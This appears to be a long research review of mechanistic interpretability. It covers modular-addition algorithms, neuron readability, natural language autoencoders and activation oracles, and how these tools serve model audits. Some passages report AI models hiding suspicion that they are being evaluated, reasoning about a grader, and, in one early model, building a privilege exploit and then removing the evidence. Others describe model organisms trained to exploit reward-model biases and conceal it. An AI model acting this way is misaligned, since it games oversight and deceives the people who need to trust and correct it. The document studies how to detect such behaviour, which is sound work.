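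Small networks trained on arithmetic allow a stricter test, because researchers can work out nearly everything these networks compute. The usual task is modular addition, which gives the remainder of a + b after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 8 + 6 is 2.

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does this. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes the method, now known as the clock algorithm, in three steps. The network turns each input into an angle, adds the two angles, and compares the result with the angle of every possible answer. Write θ(a) = 2πka/p, where the whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times the angle goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to p. The network can add angles with the identity

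cos(θ(a) + θ(b)) = cos θ(a) cos θ(b) − sin θ(a) sin θ(b)

and a similar one for the sine. It then gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(c))

which is highest when c is the right answer. With one frequency the margin is tiny. For p = 113, the best wrong answer gets more than 0.998 of the right answer's score. Networks therefore add the scores from several frequencies, which agree on the right answer and mostly disagree on the others.

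*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) showed that some networks also place the inputs on a circle, but then take the point halfway between them. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 2 and 0 lies towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on a clock, and 7 and 1 are at opposite ends of the same line through the centre. The midpoint of every pair that adds up to 2 lies on this line, and each other sum has its own line, so the lines divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza.

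The network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. It doesn't have to multiply the inputs' coordinates, as the clock does. Averaging them and then taking something like an absolute value is enough, and an MLP can do that. The score for c becomes

|cos((θ(a) − θ(b))/2)| · cos(θ(a) + θ(b) − θ(c))

The extra factor at the front shrinks as the inputs move apart on the circle. The numbers 10 and 4 also add up to 2 on a clock face, but they are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. The network therefore gets no information about their sum at this frequency and has to use other frequencies.

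Researchers can tell the two algorithms apart by checking whether a network's scores depend on the difference between a and b, as they do in a pizza but not in a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* found that networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other as their width and the strength of their attention varied. Many networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. So even a correct account of the algorithm in one design could be wrong for another.

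### How abstract a description has to be

Networks with the same algorithm also differ in their details. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied networks trained to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations such as the symmetries of a polygon. The proposed algorithm replaces each operation with a matrix chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. Modular addition is one case, where the matrices are rotations and each frequency gives a different set. Four networks trained from different seeds on addition with p = 113 all solved the task almost perfectly, with these frequencies:

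| Seed | Frequencies | Variation in the output scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 96.9% |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 | 96.7% |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 | 95.2% |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 97.9% |

The algorithm accounts for nearly all of every network's output, but 56 is the only frequency that two of them share. Nothing in the task favours one frequency over another, because multiplying every input by the same number, modulo 113, leaves a valid addition problem and turns each frequency into a different one. But such a multiplication can't explain all the differences between the networks. Seeds 1 and 4 both have three frequencies, and no multiplier turns one set into the other.

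The account fits other groups less well. For the symmetries of a regular 59-sided polygon, it explained only 46% to 68% of the variation in three networks' output scores. These networks may use the same algorithm with a lot of noise, or they may also do something the account leaves out.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one scheme, which it compares to the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, for example, the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 14. In a pizza network with p = 59, a neuron with frequency 15 peaks every 59/15 = 3.93 numbers, so if it fires strongly at one number, it also fires strongly four places further on. Such neurons roughly locate a number within a short cycle. Neurons with other frequencies locate it within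 other cycles, and only one number matches all of these positions.

The paper also renumbered the inputs to make neurons with different frequencies comparable. For the neuron above, this means counting in steps of four. Because 4 × 15 is 60, which is 1 modulo 59, the neuron then goes through a single smooth wave over all 59 inputs. After renumbering, the pizza network's neurons looked the same as the simple neurons found elsewhere, and a clock network showed the same pattern of cycles.

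Whether two networks "learned the same algorithm" therefore depends on the description:

| Description of the network | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| It adds modulo p | Every network that learned the task |
| It combines several cycles of different lengths | Clocks and pizzas |
| Its scores don't depend on the difference between the inputs | Clocks |
| It uses the frequencies 16, 30 and 56 | One of the four seeds |

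The broadest description is true of any correct network, including one that memorised every sum, so it doesn't explain how the network works. The description in terms of cycles does exclude some networks, since we wouldn't expect one that memorised the sums to have neurons that peak at regular intervals. But to predict which sums a network will handle poorly, a researcher also has to know whether it uses the Pizza algorithm and which frequencies it has.

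This affects how interpretability papers should phrase their conclusions. Even if the experiments behind it were flawless, a claim about frequency 16 would not hold after retraining with a new seed, whereas a claim about cycles would still hold with a new seed and a different architecture.

### Directions carried through shared prompts

Nobody can write down the algorithm of a whole language model, so researchers compare directions instead. A plain cosine is no use between model families, whose coordinates are unrelated. Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, get around this by describing each direction in terms of the same 300 prompts, which they call anchors:

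1. Run the anchors through each model, record the activation at the last token of each, and subtract the average.
2. Find a direction for a property in the usual way, as a difference between two average activations.
3. Compute the cosine between this direction and each anchor's activation. The resulting 300 numbers describe the direction in a form that any other model can share.
4. To move the direction to a new model, average these lists over several source models, then add up the new model's anchor activations with the averaged numbers as weights.

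The new model needs no labelled examples. Kim and Han tested this on ten properties, including sentiment, toxicity and whether a prompt is a mathematics problem. The lists for the same property had an average cosine of 0.79 between Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi models. When one of these four was the new model, a classifier trained on the other models was 83% accurate at identifying which of the ten properties a prompt had.

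Gemma was an exception: its lists had an average cosine of only 0.19 with those of the other four, and some pointed the opposite way. When Gemma was the new model, the ten-way classifier recognised 1% of the mathematics prompts and none of the toxic ones. The separate detectors for these two properties still ranked Gemma's prompts well, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.93. Some of the information had therefore carried over, but the classifier could no longer distinguish the properties.

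Gemma might represent these properties differently, or the method might suit it badly. Comparing two models by their cosines with anchors allows for a rotation between them but not for stretching along some dimensions, and a few dimensions with very large values could distort all 300 cosines. Rescaling each dimension before the comparison would be a simple way to test whether the method is the problem.

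The agreement among the other four is also less impressive than 0.79 suggests, for two reasons. For some properties, Kim and Han took the positive and negative examples from different datasets. Their toxic examples are online comments and their non-toxic ones are news items, so the "toxicity" direction may largely separate comments from news. They also used only one layer per model, which they chose from a grid of depths because the families agreed best there. As the best result of that search, 0.79 is evidence that well-matched layers exist, but it doesn't measure how well an arbitrary layer would match.

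### One counterpart or a band of layers

Earlier methods for moving probes and steering vectors between models mostly matched each layer to a single counterpart, usually the layer at the same relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learn the correspondence between layers from data. Their method, MATCHA, predicts all of a target model's activations from a source model's activations on the same prompt. It rebuilds each target layer by taking a weighted average of all the source layers and passing the result through a map that every layer shares. The weights are positive, add up to 1 and can change from prompt to prompt. Researchers can see directly from the weights which source layers matter for each target layer.

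Sudakov and colleagues trained these maps for 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Deeper target layers drew on deeper source layers, and each drew on several neighbouring source layers. The table compares MATCHA with two fixed ways of pairing layers, using recall at 1, the share of retrievals in which the correct item ranks first.

| How source layers are chosen | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
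|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights (MATCHA) | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Same relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| Weights based on CKA | 0.544 | 0.634 | 0.567 |

Limiting MATCHA to one source layer per target layer, or to the few with the highest weights, made every retrieval score worse. But spreading the weight over many layers isn't enough, since the CKA version also does this and did much worse than using a single layer at the same relative depth. This fits the earlier evidence that a high CKA score is a poor predictor of what will transfer.

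The bands don't prove that what a layer does in one model is spread over several layers in the other. Neighbouring layers share a residual stream and hold much the same information, so averaging them could reduce noise even if only one were the true counterpart. The shared map may also contribute to the bands. Directions rotate with depth, and a single map can't account for this rotation, but changing the mixture of layers can partly compensate.

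An older method called Command-V avoids that problem by fitting a separate map for each pair of layers. It did even worse (0.541 for models of similar size), probably because it had too little data. The training data contain about 1,000 prompts and the models are at least 1,500 dimensions wide, so a plain regression has more unknowns than examples.

Training MATCHA between two seeds of the same model would be a useful control. If each layer drew on a band of layers in that case too, the bands would be little evidence of how different model families distribute computation across layers. Until someone does this, relative depth is a reasonable first guess about where to look in another model. Researchers should also test the neighboring layers, since there is no good evidence that a single layer is the right one.

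The learned maps also transferred a hallucination probe from one model to another better than the alternatives did. This supports the claim that a tool built for one model can work on another trained separately, however one interprets the bands.

### InceptionV1's unreadable last layer

Universality matters for negative findings too. Researchers long cited the last layer of InceptionV1 as evidence that neural networks are tangled, because almost none of its neurons seemed to have a clear meaning. Olah and colleagues had described a neuron in an earlier layer that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They explained such neurons, called polysemantic, by superposition, in which features share neurons. This helped persuade the field to study learned dictionaries such as SAEs instead of neurons.

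In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, rejects this explanation and instead blames weak tools for examining the later layers and an architecture that made those layers overflow. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons are easy to interpret.

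The original observation held when Cammarata trained the old architecture again, as its deep layers were still messy. But it did not hold for neural networks in general.

One readable network doesn't refute superposition, since the changes might have given the last layer more usable capacity. A better test is to reduce capacity, which should force a network to use the same neurons for unrelated things if superposition is right. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that all were broadly readable. The smaller versions had more general neurons, such as one for all cars, while the larger versions had several for particular kinds of car.

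But calling something "readable" is a judgement, and with enough imagination people can find a common theme in many odd mixtures. *Zoom In* said that the cat-and-car neuron was not responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. A fairer test than looking for a theme would be to show the neuron V shapes without cats or cars, and cats and cars without the V.

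### From one image model to language models

Cammarata extends the argument to language models. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons.

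Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mess to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think it responded to two unrelated things. Cammarata also warns that the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing.

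A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea with less reliance on judgement in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short written description of a neuron, a second model could tell text on which the neuron fires from random text 95% of the time. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations well enough to undo 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible simulation could.

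The 73% is the more convincing number because random text is an easy comparison. A description as vague as "places in the western United States" would help a judge separate text about Colorado from random text, even if the neuron fires only on Colorado. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Some independent evidence supports working with neurons directly. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites Arora and colleagues, who found that circuits made of neurons were about as small and faithful as circuits made of SAE features for the task of matching verbs to their subjects. Neurons also avoid one source of instability, because they don't depend on a second training run. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoder features, apart from those that copy single neurons, varied with the transcoder's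 training seed.

However, the study's sparsity figure didn't hold in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, compared with the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. In the model Tigges and colleagues used, the share was about 18% when counting an always-active expert that they had left untouched.

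The share fell with size in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, but the number of neurons rose:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

These counts show that someone who wants to explain one prediction of a large model has to combine the meanings of many neurons. Each neuron may still have a clear meaning, however many others are active.

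### Potts, Hilton and the limits of labels

*Media Monitor* also reports objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall outlook.

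Calling the idea a hunch was fair in October, but is less fair now that Tigges and colleagues have tested it with measured predictions. Potts's other point is still correct. A label describes when a neuron fires, but a researcher also has to know what the model does with hundreds of thousands of such signals at once. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because Hilton's figure concerns how the whole model works, while Cammarata's concerns individual parts. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

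testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that interpretability was supposed to warn of unexpected behaviour, including behaviour outside the training data, and that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether these methods work on their private architectures. A description based on ordinary text may well miss a job that a neuron does only in rare situations.

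Readable neurons also may not recur when a model is trained again. In GPT-2, only a few percent of neurons have a close counterpart in a second training run. The finding that about 90% of neurons have one main job comes from a very different model, and nobody has measured both figures in the same one. If both held in one model, most of its readable neurons would be specific to one training run, and a developer who trained a new model from scratch would have to label its neurons again. Reusing labels is more promising after fine-tuning, because each neuron keeps its place and a researcher can check whether the old label still predicts when it fires.

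## Tools that put one layer's activations into words

Two newer tools use a language model to describe a whole activation in sentences, so researchers don't have to combine many labels for neurons or SAE features. Both tools usually take the activation from a single layer, and the description can depend on which layer is used.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method developed at Anthropic. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like an SAE with English text in place of the list of features. It consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under study:

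1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one word of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
2. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and produces a vector ĥ. It keeps the model's layers only up to the one that h came from.

Training lowers the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that let the reconstructor approximate h more closely.

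This objective doesn't require readable English, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both models on summaries that Claude writes of the text leading up to each activation. During reinforcement learning, they also penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting point.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

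1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and use. The reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens. Covering several layers with separate NLAs would multiply both the training compute and the number of tokens.

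### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations, such as whether the model suspects that it is being tested. As Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) describe in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, researchers usually make one by fine-tuning a copy of the model on activations paired with questions whose answers they already know. The oracles in their study were trained on activations from about 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through Qwen3-8B, and the experiments used layer 18 of 36.

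A researcher can ask an oracle about a specific property, but the question also suggests an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%. An NLA produces its description without a question, so a mention of a suspicion is stronger evidence. But the description may leave out what the researcher wanted to know.

### Audits of Claude models

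Anthropic used NLAs while testing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA descriptions mentioned the other language long before the model switched to it, as if the model had classed the user as a non-native English speaker. This led them to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not.

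They also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

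Bazzani and Mossing (2026) mention two later cases in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, NLAs revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit to gain extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLAs described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

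The NLAs for Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 3.5 read a layer two-thirds of the way through the network. An experiment with a model organism suggests what they can miss by reading only that layer. Anthropic researchers had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training). They then trained it to exploit most of those biases and conceal this.

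An NLA trained just before the midpoint of this model produced terms related to reward models, and sometimes the name of the Oxford study, even for generic prompts. The output of NLAs trained at two-thirds depth often mentioned individual biases but never the reward models behind them. An auditor using only the later layer could have found the odd behaviours without learning what connected them. The researchers knew to try the earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there, but an auditor of a new model wouldn't have such a finding to guide them.

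The verbalizer started as a copy of the organism, so it could have produced the study's name from its own weights without using the activation. The terms did not appear with the NLAs at two-thirds depth, which makes this less likely if those NLAs also started from the organism, because their weights would have contained the same information.

The layer also mattered for interventions. The researchers changed the planned rhyme in an NLA description from "rabbit" to "mouse", then replaced the model's activation with one reconstructed from the edited text. Haiku 3.5 consistently wrote "mouse" when they did this at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. This replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6 at the layer its NLA used. Steering Opus 4.6 with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions did work about half the time.

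There is less evidence about retraining. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully.

### False claims and how to catch them

NLA descriptions contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

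Fraser-Taliente and colleagues propose several ways to judge which claims to trust. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more often true. A researcher can also delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

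These results all concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text itself. Claims about what the model is thinking need separate evidence. For example, when a rigged calculator returned 492, Opus 4.6 ignored it and reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

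Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that good reconstruction is the wrong test of a description. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues apply this to a model's suspicion that it is being tested. When they made test prompts more realistic, the NLA measure fell or stayed the same, as it should if it tracks suspicion. But it would also fall if the activation merely encoded how artificial a prompt looks, which is a fair objection to calling the state a belief. The objection matters less when an auditor only wants to know which of two tests looks more like a test to the model.

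The best reply to the objection comes from editing descriptions. In one experiment, the system prompt gave Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two reconstructions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with random steering. Šekrst and Geld answer that the vector may act like an added instruction. Because that is possible, the experiment shows only that the description's content can influence the choice, not that the model held the belief described.

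Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by adding a reward during a short final phase of training. The reward came from a judge model that checked each claim against the text and its likely continuations. Checkable claims became more accurate, but using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague instead. The reward did not cover claims about the model's inner state, so the improvement gives no direct reason to trust those claims more.

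### Reading layers 8 to 35 of Qwen3-8B

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA should use more than one layer. They trained their baseline NLA for Qwen3-8B on layer 24 of 36, again two-thirds of the way through, and then gave it activations from other layers.

One test used 20 model organisms, each trained to give clues to a secret word without saying it. A judge read the NLA's description and made three guesses at the word. For six of the words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), the baseline recovered the secret more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. In another test, the researchers added a steering vector for one of 58 concepts at layer 12. The NLA mentioned the concept more reliably when given the activation from layer 12 or 18 than when given the one from layer 24.

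An NLA trained on one layer also works at others, probably in part because the layers share a residual stream. The shared stream may also explain why the injected concept was harder to find at layer 24, since the layers in between had added more to the stream. The secret-word result shows only that the best layer can depend on the word. It doesn't show that early layers are generally better, because Bazzani and Mossing singled out six organisms with this pattern.

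They then trained an NLA that receives 28 activations from the same token, one from each layer from 8 to 35. Its reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. They added two further changes in turn:

| Change | What improved | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 8 to 35 as input | Secret words found in early layers, injected concepts | Other tests were about the same or better |
| A learned summary of earlier tokens | Dating a passage from an old book | Other tests were about the same |
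| Brief training against false claims | Accuracy of checkable claims | Detection of injected concepts got worse |

They point out that part of the first improvement was almost guaranteed, because the new input included the layer where they had injected the concepts.

None of the changes made much difference to the results on two tests. One was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer, and the other was to identify the age group of a blog's author. The activations may contain little of this information, in which case adding layers can't help.

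The objective may also limit what the extra layers contribute. If a fact from layer 10 doesn't help rebuild layer 24, the verbalizer gets no reward for mentioning it. Bazzani and Mossing tried rebuilding five layers instead of one and found no clear benefit. They also found that after the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less useful for dating books and for identifying how Qwen solved mathematics problems, even though reconstruction kept improving. This supports Šekrst and Geld's point that reconstruction and explanation are different goals.

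### The same trait, trained in different ways

Another weakness of tests on model organisms is that the way researchers create a trait may make it unusually easy to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 organisms from two small models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless traits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military.

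They used three kinds of training on a finished model:

- Transcript training uses example conversations that show the trait.
- Document training uses invented articles, advertisements and similar texts that express it indirectly.
- Preference training (DPO, or direct preference optimisation) uses pairs of replies in which the preferred reply shows the trait.

Each came in two versions, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. A seventh method, integrated training, is meant to be more realistic. It puts the trait into less than 2.5% of the examples in a full preference-training stage. For OLMo, this was the developer's original stage. The researchers also made 96 "students" by training a clean model on replies from either an organism built from the other base model or a model that had only been told to show the trait.

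An organism that shows its trait more often might be easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until the variants with the same trait showed it about equally often. In the OLMo organisms, the rates on relevant prompts were 23% to 31% for the cake facts, 9% to 15% for Italian food and 75% to 81% for submarines. The researchers excluded the submarine organisms made by document training from the main results because some revealed the trait in ordinary output.

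To test for detection, they gave an activation oracle the difference between the organism's activations and those of the model it came from, using prompts unrelated to the trait. Another model, which didn't know the trait, tried to identify it from the oracle's answers. These are the average success rates:

| How the model got the trait | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all seven methods | 41.1% |
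| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Student of a transcript-trained organism | 28.9% |
| Student of a document-trained organism | 21.7% |
| Student of a preference-trained organism | 5.6% |

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in almost every comparison. No other ranking of the training methods held across traits and base models. Mixing in unrelated data made the trait harder for the oracle to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and about the same in four. Submarine organisms trained on fully synthetic data were harder to read than those trained on data adapted from existing collections.

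Chance variation between training runs doesn't seem to explain these differences. When the researchers retrained the OLMo cake organisms with the data in two other orders, the scores hardly changed. That is encouraging for findings about models retrained the same way, but the cake trait was generally hard to detect, so the scores had little room to vary.

The organisms are very small and their traits are harmless, so the percentages may not apply to deception in a large model. The tests were also easier than many real audits because they included an earlier version of the model to subtract. The tools generally did worse without one.

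### Which layer revealed the trait

Szablewski and colleagues also compared layers in the 16-layer OLMo organisms. They applied the logit lens to the difference in activations and added up the probability it gave to words related to the trait. Here are four of their organisms, with rounded values:

| Organism | Layer 7 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines, transcripts only | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.687 |
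| Submarines, integrated | 0.0001 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| Cake facts, documents only | 0.0002 | 0.004 | 0.024 |
| Italian food, integrated | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |

The lens's output showed almost nothing of the submarine trait at layer 7, the middle layer, but far more at layers 14 and 15. The trait dominated the output at the last layer, so a researcher who looked only at the middle layer would have missed it.

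Italian food doesn't fit this pattern, because most of its variants scored highest at layer 7. Those scores may be noise, since they were no higher than the noise level the researchers estimated by using the judge for one trait on organisms with a different trait. Of the seven training methods, integrated training made Italian food the easiest to detect with the logit lens, but only because of the score at layer 7. If only layers 14 and 15 were used, integrated training would come second.

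Steering had no single best layer either. The researchers steered each organism with its average difference in activations and asked a model to guess the trait from the resulting text. This worked considerably better at the middle layer than at the later ones for Italian food, but considerably worse for submarines. Activation oracles could work well at either layer 7 or layer 14. One layer often worked much better than the other, but which one varied.

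The main results use each tool's best layer for each organism. This is reasonable for comparing training methods, but choosing that layer requires knowing the trait. An auditor who had to pick one layer in advance would find the trait no more often than in these results, and probably less often.

### What a negative result is worth

A tool's description may omit a trait because the model lacks it, because the trait is easier to detect at another layer or token, or because the tool missed information that was there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a clear case of missed information in a test where Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated. The NLA descriptions did not mention the suspicion, even at tokens next to that statement.

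Bersia and Gaintseva showed that an oracle can learn to omit a model's secret. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, then trained oracles on the original model and on these versions. For models that were trained only on the word game and would give clues, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

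A probe on the oracle's own layer 33 identified the word far more often than chance, so the information had still reached the oracle. Removing the fine-tuning from the oracle's layers 18 to 23 made the oracle give the right word a higher probability again. The oracle may have learned to ignore a concept that was present in every training example, because it didn't help tell the right answers apart. Using the same oracle on more layers of the audited model might not fix this.

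The value of a negative result depends on how often the tool would have detected the trait. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability p that the model has the trait, and the tool detects it with probability d when it is present and never raises a false alarm. After a negative result, the probability that the model has the trait is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Starting from p = 0.5, if a tool with a 94% detection rate finds nothing, the probability falls to 6%. At the 41.1% average rate for directly trained organisms, it falls only to 37%, and at the 10.8% rate for integrated training, only to 47%. These rates come from repeated attempts on a few models, so they are only a rough guide to a real audit.

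Reading a second layer helps if the tool tends to miss different traits there. If it detects 40% of traits at each layer and its misses are independent, a second negative result lowers the probability that the model has the trait from 38% to 26%. If it misses the same traits at both layers, the second result doesn't change the probability.

An auditor who reads every layer still needs to know the detection rate, and success on one model organism is a poor guide to it. After measuring a 94% detection rate on an easy organism, the auditor would estimate a 6% risk of missing a trait. But if the trait arose during ordinary training and was as hard to detect as traits from integrated training, the risk would be nearly eight times as high.

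This misplaced confidence could spread beyond researchers. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes it as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes such language literally will clear a model because the tool gave no incriminating description. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on model organisms made in several ways, including students of preference-trained organisms, which take few resources to make but are hard to interpret.
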